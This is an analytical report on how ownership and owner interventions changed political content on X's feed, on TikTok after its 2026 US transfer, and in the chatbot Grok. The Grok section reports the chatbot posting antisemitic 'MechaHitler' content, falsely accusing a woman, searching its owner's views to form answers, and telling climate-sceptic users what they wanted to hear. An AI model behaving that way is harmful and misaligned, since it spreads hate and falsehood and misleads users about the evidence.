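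About a quarter of users had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. As in *Buying Followers*, party loyalty did not change.

The ranked feed favoured conservative posts. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were 3 percent more likely. Posts from news organisations were 58 percent less likely to appear there.

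People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move back to the left. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. People who choose different feeds may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure. If this explanation is right, restoring an old ranking system would not undo the new one's effects on users.

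Other research on X's ranking is less consistent. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) also assigned users at random and also found less news in the ranked feed, but the news that remained was less extreme and slightly more reliable. Both results can be true, because one concerns news and the other concerns all political posts. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara's *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) reviews earlier studies of the platform. Some found that ranking amplified partisan content, while others found that it showed users a more diverse political mix.

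### Did Musk correct an earlier slant?

Musk's supporters say Twitter had favoured the left and that he corrected this. DW's *Twitter rolls back policy barring COVID misinformation* (2022) reports that they called the end of the COVID-19 rule a win for free speech, and GBH (2022) quoted a user who said Twitter had used the rule to silence people. National Catholic Register's *Twitter Ends Speech Restrictions on Transgender Issues* makes a similar argument about the ban on misgendering, which Twitter had used to restrict critics of the transgender movement.

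This argument is reasonable for the written rules. People disagree politically about how to refer to transgender people, and a platform that bans one side's usage has taken a position. Removing the ban also has political effects, so whether it counts as a correction depends on which rule one considers neutral.

The argument is much weaker for ranking. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports an experiment from before the sale, in which Twitter kept nearly two million daily users on an unranked feed for comparison. Although Twitter's users leaned left, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The 2023 experiment therefore can't show that Musk created the conservative tilt it found.

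Correcting a slant also would not require giving the owner more attention. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared real users' ranked and chronological feeds, apparently from the months between the sale and when Twitter was renamed X in July 2023. Musk's account gained disproportionately from the ranking. The company told eSafety that it did not artificially amplify any individual account. Both could be true if Musk's posts attracted more replies and likes, but Serlin and Yorgason list extra content from Musk among the company's changes to its algorithm.

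Magalhães and colleagues reject the idea of a correction. They argue that X developed "platform illiberalism", in which an owner changes how speech is controlled on a platform and uses the platform to help illiberal politicians. Jones (2026) sets out the stages in *Musk's Twitter takeover highlights dangers of owner-dominated social media platforms*. The company first simplified its moderation system by removing safety teams and advisory groups. Decisions about rules and promotion then became concentrated around Musk. Finally, he used this power to support political groups he favoured, including the far right in the United States, Britain and Germany, and to weaken his critics.

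Magalhães says that moderation at X "was changed and used differently", not simply stopped. An example in Hickey and colleagues' paper fits this description. X came to treat "cisgender", a standard word for people who are not transgender, as a slur. This was a new restriction, so the owner's aim was not only to reduce restrictions.

The evidence for the first two stages is good, since the staff cuts and Musk's personal role are well documented. The third depends on a judgement about his purpose. The chronology that Magalhães and colleagues compiled can show that he helped certain politicians, but not how much of X's conservative tilt he intended. Some of the tilt could have come from the older ranking system, returning users or the departure of liberals.

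### Why the separate effects are hard to measure

Musk changed staff, rules, account bans and verification within about a month. Özturan and colleagues used monthly averages, so no statistical method could separate the effects of these changes in their data. *Buying Followers* likewise measures the combined effect of everything that happened after the sale. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues isolates the effect of ranking, but only after the other changes had taken place. The same ranking system might have had a weaker effect with the old moderators and without the restored accounts.

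The effect of ending the misgendering ban looks easier to isolate, because the ban ended months after most of the other changes. Posts with transphobic slurs surged in April 2023, but a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender woman began that month and is a simpler explanation.

Staff cuts remain the least understood of these changes, because nobody has compared users affected by them with similar users who were not. X could have made that comparison by reducing moderation in some countries before others. Outsiders would now struggle to repeat the earlier counts, because the company restricted researchers' access to its data in 2023. Özturan and colleagues lost access that May and could not find out whether the decline in news quality continued.

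## TikTok in the United States after the 2026 transfer of ownership

On 22 January 2026 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, transferred the app's American operations to a new company with mostly American owners. Within days, users accused those owners of suppressing posts critical of President Trump. A power cut is a better explanation for most of what users noticed than a decision by the owners. It is much harder to say whether the transfer has changed the feed since then, because the new company has disclosed little about its plans for the ranking algorithm.

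### Who owns and controls what

A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States, or app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app. It also ruled out any continuing "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the American business, including cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm. The law took effect on 19 January 2025, but Trump delayed its enforcement several times. In *Executive Order 14352*, Trump (2025) determined that a proposed joint venture would satisfy the law's conditions.

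Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* lists the owners.

| Holder | Share | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, an American cloud company | 15% | Managing investor; hosts the data and the algorithm; helps review the code |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% | Managing investor |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm | 15% | Managing investor |
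| Eight other investors | 35.1% | Investors |
| ByteDance | 19.9% | Owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture |

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), affiliates of existing ByteDance investors were to hold nearly a third of the venture. Together with ByteDance, they would hold about half of it.

The venture decides what TikTok allows and removes in the United States. Its seven-member board has an American majority and includes Shou Chew, who runs TikTok worldwide. The venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, and its head of security, Will Farrell, had both worked at TikTok. TikTok's American service thus got a new controller but managers from the existing company, whereas Musk began dismissing Twitter's top executives on the day he bought it. ByteDance's side of the business kept advertising and shopping. Fortune (2026) noted that the arrangement closely resembles one ByteDance had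 proposed years earlier.

American law already applied to TikTok in the United States. The deal was supposed to remove the influence of a second jurisdiction, China. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, so American officials feared that China could make ByteDance hand over data or alter the feed.

The terms of the licence, which are not public, largely determine whether the deal removed that influence. Trump's order puts the operation of the algorithm under the venture's control. However, according to *The TikTok saga* (Sifaoui, 2026), Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it alone or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. Markey (2026), a Democratic US senator, asked the venture whether ByteDance had supplied a single copy of the code or would keep overseeing it. If ByteDance keeps supplying updates, the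 venture has less control over ranking than over moderation.

### What it means to retrain the algorithm

A recommendation algorithm combines code with weights learned from records of what people watched, liked or skipped. To retrain it on American data, engineers repeat the learning step using records from American users. The executive order requires this retraining for every recommendation model that uses American user data. According to an internal memo quoted by Axios, the purpose was a feed "free from outside manipulation".

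New America's *Trump's TikTok Deal Is Less About Security, and More About Consolidating Power* (2026) points out that retraining the recommendation model can change what Americans see while keeping the app's look and feel. That change can be political without anyone intending it. If Americans watch partisan videos longer than viewers elsewhere, a model trained only on American users' data may recommend more of those videos.

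Retraining could also leave a deliberate bias in place. If the code contains a rule that demotes a subject after the model has scored each video, new weights do not remove it, and reviewers would have to find it themselves. Markey cites a 2024 Justice Department declaration that put the code at about two billion lines and reported Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. Even then, reviewers might struggle to tell a subtle political adjustment from an ordinary commercial one.

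Markey also asked whether the venture would retrain the whole core system or only parts of it, which data it would use and when it would finish. The venture had published no timetable by 29 May 2026. A TikTok spokeswoman said in February that the algorithm had not changed since the new investors took over (NHPR, *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary*, 2026). If she was right, retraining cannot have caused the complaints in January.

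### New terms and the first complaints

TikTok's written terms changed immediately after the transfer. Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, compared the documents published on 23 January with earlier versions. TikTok now had separate terms for the United States, unlike LiveJournal, which had imposed its Russian terms on users everywhere. The new privacy policy covered precise location and users' conversations with TikTok's AI tools.

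These rules are about data, and TikTok said its content rules had not changed. Duong and Naidu's list of documents is consistent with that statement, since it does not include TikTok's community guidelines. Not every new data rule is evidence of the new owners' influence, because TikTok's European policy had covered precise location since October 2025.

The 2026 privacy policy weakened one limit on ByteDance. The 2024 policy allowed other companies in the corporate group remote access to user data only "as needed", and the 2026 policy dropped that condition. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026), which scores privacy policies quantitatively, found that the 2026 version did worse on transparency and user protection, mainly because of this deletion.

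In one complaint about content, Scott Wiener, a California state senator, posted that his video about letting people sue federal immigration (ICE) agents had zero views, The Deep Dive reported. Other users thought TikTok was hiding videos about the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti, a protester in Minneapolis. Some could not send the word "Epstein", the surname of the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, in a private message.

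The suspicion was understandable because Larry Ellison, who runs Oracle, is a close ally of Trump, and Trump's past connection to Epstein had troubled his administration for months. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told NHPR that the TikTok law had in effect let the president choose the new owners.

On 26 January Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, announced a review and asked the state's Department of Justice to decide whether TikTok had broken the law. His office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed criticism of Trump, according to The Star's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026). In one such test, according to Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts*, the governor's staff tried to send a message containing "Epstein" and received a warning that it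 might violate community guidelines.

Users who could not send the word "Epstein" in a TikTok direct message needed to try other words as well to find out whether the name was banned. The Express Tribune's *Is TikTok DM blocking word Epstein in US?* (2026) describes tests in which TikTok also blocked harmless one-word messages such as "test", but let "Epstein" through in a full sentence. A ban on the name should have blocked the sentence and allowed "test". NPR's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026) reports that when NPR tried the word, some people could send it and others could not. TikTok said it had no rule against the name and was still looking for the cause. It is unclear why a technical fault would produce a warning about community guidelines, but users who saw that warning had good reason to think a moderator or a filter had blocked the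 message for its content.

Oracle blamed the disruption on a power cut at one of its data centres during a winter storm. Oracle part-owned TikTok's US business and ran the data centre, so its explanation needed an independent check. TikTok said on 1 February that its service was fully restored, according to PetaPixel's *After a Disastrous First Week, TikTok US Says its Service is Restored* (2026).

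### Recipes disappeared too

For Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other academics tracked public posts containing selected keywords from 1 to 29 January. Three keywords came directly from the complaints about censorship: "ice", "alex pretti" and "renee good". (An ICE agent had killed Renee Good in Minneapolis earlier that month.) Two more were "trump" and "epstein". For comparison, they tracked words with no obvious political content, including "recipe" and "oscar".

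Posts about recipes, ICE, Pretti and Good all fell almost to zero on 25 January, the day of the reported outage and three days after the transfer. Suppression of political videos should not have affected the posts about recipes. Posts about ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. Total views of political and non-political videos also fell sharply together and then began to recover.

The timing and the comparison therefore both favour the outage as the explanation. So does the recovery, because posts returned while the new owners were still in charge. The zero views on Wiener's video the next morning are also consistent with the outage, since NPR reported that the fault left some videos with no views.

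The outage does not explain every complaint. The Deep Dive mentions a freelance writer who posted three videos the day after the transfer, two days before the outage, and saw TikTok label two of them "ineligible for recommendation". But three videos from one person are weak evidence of a change without data on how often TikTok applied that label before the transfer.

Guinaudeau and his colleagues acknowledge that TikTok could have hidden a small number of posts without visibly changing the totals. If 10,000 posts a day mentioned ICE, for example, hiding 100 of them would be indistinguishable from ordinary daily variation. The keywords also did not distinguish posts critical of Trump from favourable ones, so TikTok could have hidden critical posts undetected if a similar number of favourable posts replaced them. The researchers could not see private messages, so they could not test the original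 "Epstein" complaint. They also had no access to individual feeds, so they could not check whether TikTok was recommending less political content.

They warn that false accusations can do harm through a "Suspect's Dividend". If people will accuse a company of favouring the government whatever it does, the company has less to lose by favouring it.

### The April audit

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, looked for a more specific kind of suppression. They chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects: immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. From 3 to 28 April 2026 they recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos every hour, which produced 556,946 observations. To compare large and small accounts, they calculated views per thousand followers:

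reach = 1,000 × views ÷ followers

The answer depended on what they counted as one observation. The table gives p, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sides did not really differ.

| What they counted | Trump | Israel and Palestine |
|---|---|---|
| Each hourly observation | Too small for the software to represent | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| Each video | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
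| Each account | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The first row looks like overwhelming evidence of suppression, while the last row shows no detectable difference. The rows differ mainly because of pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of the same thing as independent. Suppose someone tests whether nurses are taller than teachers by measuring one nurse and one teacher a thousand times each. If the analysis treats the results as coming from 2,000 different people, a difference between the professions will appear nearly certain, even though the data contain only two people.

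Hourly view counts have the same problem. A video's total changes little from one hour to the next, so each new reading adds very little information. Ibrahim and Girmay estimate that 173,050 hourly readings of relevant videos contained about as much information as 960 independent videos. The recorded videos came from only a few dozen accounts, and videos from one account share an audience and a style.

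They also checked how often each test gives a false positive. They shuffled the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. A sound test should report a significant gap in about 5 percent of these shuffles. The account-level test did so in 4 percent, and the hourly test in 95 percent.

Pseudoreplication explains the tiny p-values, but the two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one. Views rise more slowly than followers, so dividing views by followers makes large accounts look suppressed. Pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic, and their videos had had much less time to collect views when the researchers first recorded them.

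The account-level result is a fair correction of the hourly one, but it is weak evidence that TikTok treats both sides equally. Ibrahim and Girmay measured gaps with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(A > B) − P(B > A)

Here A and B are the reach of accounts drawn at random from the two sides. For Trump, δ was 0.08, so pro-Trump accounts had greater reach in about 54 percent of pairings, ignoring ties. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.49. Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that they found no evidence of moderate or large suppression and could rule out such effects. The second claim seems too strong, because at the upper end of the interval pro-Trump accounts would have greater reach in nearly three pairings in four.

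In the study, videos opposing Trump or supporting Palestinians did draw more likes, shares and saves per view, which shows that it could detect a fairly large difference even with so few accounts. TikTok could still have distributed those videos unfairly, since a platform can limit the reach of videos that viewers especially like.

The audit is least informative about immigration enforcement, one of the main subjects of the January complaints, because only 11 accounts posted relevant videos. It is also limited as a test of the new owners because it uses TikTok's public view counts, which are worldwide, while the joint venture controls only the American service. Views from other countries could therefore hide a drop in American views, particularly for accounts with large foreign audiences.

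### A tilt that predates the sale

Ibrahim and Girmay collected all their data after the transfer, so they could not have shown whether it changed anything. A gap in April between TikTok's treatment of the two sides might already have existed for years. If there was no gap, TikTok might always have treated them alike, or the new owners might have removed an earlier bias.

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) provides the best baseline. The researchers ran 323 experiments in Texas, New York and Georgia with "sock puppets", fake accounts that researchers control. They trained each account on Democratic or Republican videos and recorded what TikTok then recommended. They therefore measured the feed directly, which neither 2026 analysis did.

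Republican accounts received about 11.5 percent more content that matched their party than Democratic accounts did, according to PsyPost. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 percent more content from the opposing party than Republican accounts did. Yasir Zaki, a co-author, said differences in how people engage with the content could not explain the pattern.

TikTok's feed already favoured Republican content while ByteDance controlled it, so finding the same tilt today would not be evidence against Oracle or its partners. There would be reason to suspect them if the tilt grew after the transfer while feeds outside the venture's control stayed the same. The April audit cannot be compared with the 2024 study to show whether the tilt grew, because the audit measured the reach of chosen accounts and the study measured what TikTok recommended. A fair test would repeat the study's sock-puppet experiments,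 preferably both before and after the venture deploys a retrained model, and allow for 2024 having been a presidential election year.

### Official inquiries

Techdirt's *Hey Gavin Newsom! Investigating TikTok's Moderation Is Just As Unconstitutional* objected to Newsom's review on the grounds that the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government, prevents California from policing a platform's moderation. If so, the state could not punish TikTok for favouring Trump even with proof. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026) still listed the matter as "under deliberation" at the end of January.

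Markey's inquiry, which began on 29 May, concerns Chinese influence. He argues that licensing the algorithm from ByteDance creates the relationship Congress tried to forbid. In a separate letter to Oracle, Markey (2026) wrote that the company had refused repeated requests to brief his staff on its role. He asked both companies to reply by 18 June and to explain who would retrain the algorithm and who would check the work.

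In July, government lawyers concluded that the administration could use TikTok again (Masnick, Bode and Gellis, 2026, *bytedance*). An earlier law bans the app from government devices if ByteDance or an entity it owns provides it. Masnick thinks the ban still applies because of ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake. Settling this dispute over legal ownership would not establish who can change the feed.

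Under the executive order, "trusted security partners", including Oracle, monitor the retrained models and give information to the Attorney General. This lets American officials watch for Chinese interference. It offers much less protection against the bias that users feared in January, because Oracle is a part-owner run by an ally of the president, and the president appointed the Attorney General.

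## Grok: an owner's complaints, prompt changes and new releases

People use the chatbot Grok in its own app and on X, where it replies publicly to anyone who tags it. The company that makes Grok has changed its parent and its name, but Elon Musk has controlled it throughout, so this is a case of an owner intervening in his own product rather than a change of control. It offers better evidence of what caused the product to change than most takeovers do, because Musk complained publicly about particular answers and his company published many of the instructions it then changed.

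### New parent companies, same controller

xAI launched Grok in 2023, acquired X on 28 March 2025 and became part of SpaceX on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the voting rules that keep Musk in charge. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect a majority of the board. Musk had 85.1 percent of all votes before SpaceX sold shares to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). In May 2026 he said that xAI would stop operating as a separate company and would become "SpaceXAI", Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) reported.

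SpaceX becoming Grok's legal owner is therefore a poor explanation for differences between Grok's answers in 2025 and 2026. The Grok name has also become a less reliable guide to whose model a product uses, because the newer Grok Bot and Grok Build run on rivals' models.

### The "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the organised killing of white people, in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the cause was an "unauthorized modification", made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to the system prompt for the bot on X. An employee had added the text without approval and xAI quickly disabled it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

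Musk grew up in South Africa and had made similar claims himself, so anyone who saw only the replies would probably have blamed him. xAI blamed an employee, and there is no public evidence that Musk knew about the edit. Removing the text stopped the replies, which shows that the text caused them but not whether the employee was trying to please Musk.

After this episode xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated record of every edit. Outsiders could then see which lines xAI had added or removed. Few other interventions by owners have left such a record. At Twitter, outsiders couldn't even establish the month in which the ranking of posts changed.

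### "Politically incorrect" claims and the antisemitic posts

In June 2025 Grok wrote that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. After a user complained that Grok was too progressive, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference.

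xAI added two instructions that weekend. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The other told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, provided it could substantiate them. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, pointed out, an update two months earlier had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

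By Tuesday 8 July Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes another thread in which Grok claimed to identify a woman from a screenshot, tagged an account, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods.

Many observers blamed these posts on the new line about "politically incorrect" claims, which had been added only days earlier. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) thought Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed too. But in its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a software update that had put discontinued instructions back into use for 16 hours. These told the bot not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the posts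 it was answering, so it could reply to extremists in the same tone they used.

xAI's explanation is plausible, and it accounts for something the published line doesn't, namely why Grok's replies were so much like the posts around them. But timing can't settle the matter, because both sets of instructions took effect shortly before the worst posts and xAI withdrew both soon afterwards. A proper test would have removed one and left the other. If xAI is right, the outsiders who were reading the prompt on GitHub had missed the instructions that did the most damage.

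### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

On 9 July, the day after the "MechaHitler" posts, Musk unveiled Grok 4, a reasoning model that works through a question in steps and shows users some of them. Users soon noticed that these steps often included a search for Musk's opinion. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this with the question "Should we colonize Mars?"

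xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, is that nobody had told Grok to do this. When a user asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. It also had the information that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said and tried to match that. A similar fault affected questions about its surname. Grok has none, so it searched the web and found jokes about "MechaHitler".

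On 15 July Willison linked to the edits xAI had made to fix both faults. xAI had added a line stating that Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It had also instructed Grok not to trust the web or X on questions about Grok's own identity. xAI later extended that instruction to cases where the user asks Grok to search those sources for an answer.

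An owner's opinions can therefore affect a product without any order from the owner. Musk's are unusually likely to do so because he posts constantly on a platform that Grok can search. xAI added a line forbidding Grok to repeat its owner's views, which suggests that the company didn't simply want Grok to repeat them. But users had already noticed the searches, and xAI may have acted out of embarrassment.

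### The New York Times test

A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so individual answers are weak evidence of a general change. The New York Times therefore tested Grok on 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters sent the questions through Grok's API, which lets programmers use the model directly, and recreated earlier versions of the chatbot by adding system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that they analysed thousands of responses.

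| Version of Grok | Change to the prompt | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2025 | None of the July changes yet | Grok won't say whether the left or the right has been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Permission for "politically incorrect" claims | Grok links the left to more violent incidents |
| 8 July and just after | xAI withdraws that permission | Answers overall swing left; genders are "potentially infinite" |
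| 11 July | Orders to be more independent and not to trust mainstream media blindly | Answers overall move right; there are only two genders |

By 11 July more than half of the 41 answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData quotes.

That split alone is weak evidence of a rightward shift, because if 35 answers each moved at random, 21 or more would move right about 16 percent of the time. The count also ignores how far each answer moved. The pattern by subject is more convincing, because random variation would be unlikely to send economic answers one way and social answers the other. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* adds that the gap between subjects had grown.

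The sequence of versions is even stronger evidence. The answers moved left when xAI withdrew an instruction and right again when it added new ones a few days later. This is close to the reversal test. If only the prompt differs, news events, new users and new training can't explain the different answers.

The Times also tried "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Decoder concludes that xAI deliberately slanted the public version. The comparison points to the prompt as the source of the slant, but it is weaker evidence of xAI's intentions, since a third of the answers went in a direction that Musk presumably didn't want. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, told the Times that such systems are "not that easy to control".

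But old prompts recreate only part of an old chatbot. On X, Grok also read the surrounding posts and searched the web, and what it found in July is no longer available. The test would also lack any instructions that xAI kept off GitHub, including the discontinued ones it blamed for the antisemitic posts. Grok 4 arrived in the same week, so some users got a new model and a new prompt almost together. The test can show how a prompt affects a given model, but not how much of the change users saw in July came from the prompt.

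It also does not identify who asked for the edits. When the July instructions appeared, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it was unclear whether Musk was behind them. Musk's own posts link him to a change in at least one answer. A user had asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it had answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", a long-standing concern of his, according to WBUR (2025). The documents behind most takeovers do not link an owner to a change this directly.

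### The case for xAI's neutrality

xAI says that it wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". Part of the record fits that aim. In 2023 an early audit by the researcher David Rozado found that Grok leaned left, and xAI promised to make it more neutral. The company could keep that promise only by moving some answers to the right. Most other chatbots also lean left on political questionnaires. Timoneda cites a study that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of one popular test. If "Unprompted Grok" resembles ChatGPT, it may be typical of chatbots without being neutral.

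Some of the edits moved Grok's answers past neutral and to the right. On political violence, Grok went from declining to choose a side to naming the left. Its answer for the greatest threat to the West changed from "misinformation" to "low fertility rates". A neutral developer might object to "misinformation" because the question has no agreed answer, but the same objection applies to "low fertility rates".

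Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* points out that there is no shared standard for what a trustworthy system should do. A neutral chatbot might refuse every contested question, give all users the same balanced answer, or side with whoever has the better evidence, and these aims conflict. In 2026, Fox News reported that a user had asked four chatbots for a yes or no on whether President Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran. Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Gemini and Claude declined to choose. Grok's admirers presented its answer as proof that it was less biased, though by most definitions its answer was no more neutral than ChatGPT's.

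### Which users get an answer

Timoneda's study avoids some of this difficulty by asking whether a system treats different users differently. Timoneda calls a system's pattern of answers and refusals its "speech regime", which on a contested topic can be one of five types:

- An engager answers most users and adapts its position to theirs.
- A fixed-position system answers most users and tells them all the same thing.
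- An abstainer refuses nearly everyone.
- A selective abstainer refuses most users but answers some groups much more than others.
- A conditional engager also refuses most of the time, but its position follows the user's when it does answer.

Timoneda registered the design before collecting the main data in July 2026. Each scripted user revealed a view over seven messages before the test question, and each conversation produced three scored answers. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and type of user. Two AI models from different developers classified each answer by whether it took a position and scored those that did from 0 to 10. The two models agreed on 93.9 percent of the classifications, and a human coder checked a sample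 of 700.

Grok 4.3 refused to take a position on abortion 85 percent of the time. When it did take one, strongly conservative users got answers close to 0 (illegal in all cases), while liberals got answers near the middle of the scale. Grok could adapt to people on both sides, since it followed users' tastes on the pizza question more closely than any other system.

On a scale where 10 matches the scientific consensus, Grok's answers on climate change averaged 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.78 for strongly sceptical users. Between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics agreed with them outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. No other system did this nearly as often. Such shifts are hard to describe as truth-seeking, because the evidence on climate change is the same for every user.

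Grok condemned Nazism in every reply, even to a user who expressed sympathy for the period. The behavior seen in the "MechaHitler" posts a year earlier did not recur in this test. However, the scripts were mild, and the test didn't include the public bot on X, where other people's posts had contributed to the problem.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda had also run the abortion script on Grok 3 in early February 2026 and kept the 250 conversations, which allow a comparison of two Grok releases using the same words and the same AI judge. Each row below covers 150 answers per release. The position is the average among answers that took a position, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

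| User | Grok 3 took a position | Its average | Grok 4.3 took a position | Its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Grok 3 told both strong liberals and moderate conservatives roughly what they wanted to hear. Grok 4.3 still did this for moderate conservatives but no longer did it for strong liberals. With refusals scored at 5, the average position moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an ordinary bias score would have shown almost no change.

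The arithmetic for strong liberals shows why. Grok 3 took a position in 34 of its 150 answers to them, at an average of 9.24, and refused the other 116 times:

(34 × 9.24 + 116 × 5) ÷ 150 = 5.96

For Grok 4.3 the same calculation gives 4.83. Scores for the answers had fallen by almost five points on a ten-point scale, but the refusals reduced the drop to about one point, and averaging over all five groups of users reduced it further.

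Grok 3 took a position in 26 percent of its answers to liberals and 7 percent of its answers to conservatives. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 22 and 25 percent. The newer release was therefore more even-handed in how often it took a position with each group, which xAI could truthfully cite as progress towards neutrality. But it was less even-handed about whom it agreed with.

Some cells in the table contain very few answers. Grok 3 took a position with strongly conservative users only twice, so its treatment of that group is close to unknown. Moderate conservatives got less conservative answers from Grok 4.3 than from Grok 3. The best-supported result is the loss of strongly pro-choice answers to strong liberals, which is based on 34 answers from Grok 3 and 44 from Grok 4.3. Several of those answers came from the same conversations, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than the same number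 of independent answers would be.

### Why the cause is out of sight

Timoneda says that the comparison shows a change but not its cause. xAI may have intended the change, since it matches Musk's public statements, or it may be a side effect of other training decisions.

Comparing Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 doesn't isolate the effect of SpaceX's acquisition of xAI, even though Timoneda tested Grok 3 in about the same week as the acquisition. Grok 3 was already an old model by then, because xAI had unveiled Grok 4 the previous July. The shift could have happened at any point in the development of the releases between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, and part of it may predate the merger.

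Much else changed at the company in the meantime. Many employees left, and in March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. In May he announced that a new Grok foundation model had finished its main training, with a lot of data from the coding tool Cursor added afterwards. Gizmodo reported that fine-tuning was under way, reinforcement learning would start within days, and he expected a public release in two to three weeks. New staff, new data and new training could each alter a model's politics unintentionally.

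If OpenAI's or Google's models had also become less willing to give liberals pro-choice answers over the same period, an industry-wide change in training would be a likelier cause than Musk. But Timoneda tested those companies' systems only in July, so there is no earlier measurement to compare. The reversal test is no longer possible either, because outsiders can't query Grok 3 any more and never had the weights of Grok 4.3.

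The 2025 prompt changes are much better understood than the 2026 release, although the release may matter more. Anyone could read the July 2025 instructions and run them again, but a change in post-training leaves no such text to examine.

### Picking candidates for the midterms

In October 2026 Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked a newer release, Grok 4.7, whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections. Convovo instructed the model to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok recommended the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Local politics made only a modest difference, and Grok still chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

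These figures exaggerate what ordinary users would see, because the question ruled out the refusals that Timoneda found so common. OpenAI objected that a test through its developer interface doesn't reflect ChatGPT, and the same caution applies to Grok. By this measure, GPT is at least as one-sided as Grok, even though OpenAI tells its models to have no political agenda.

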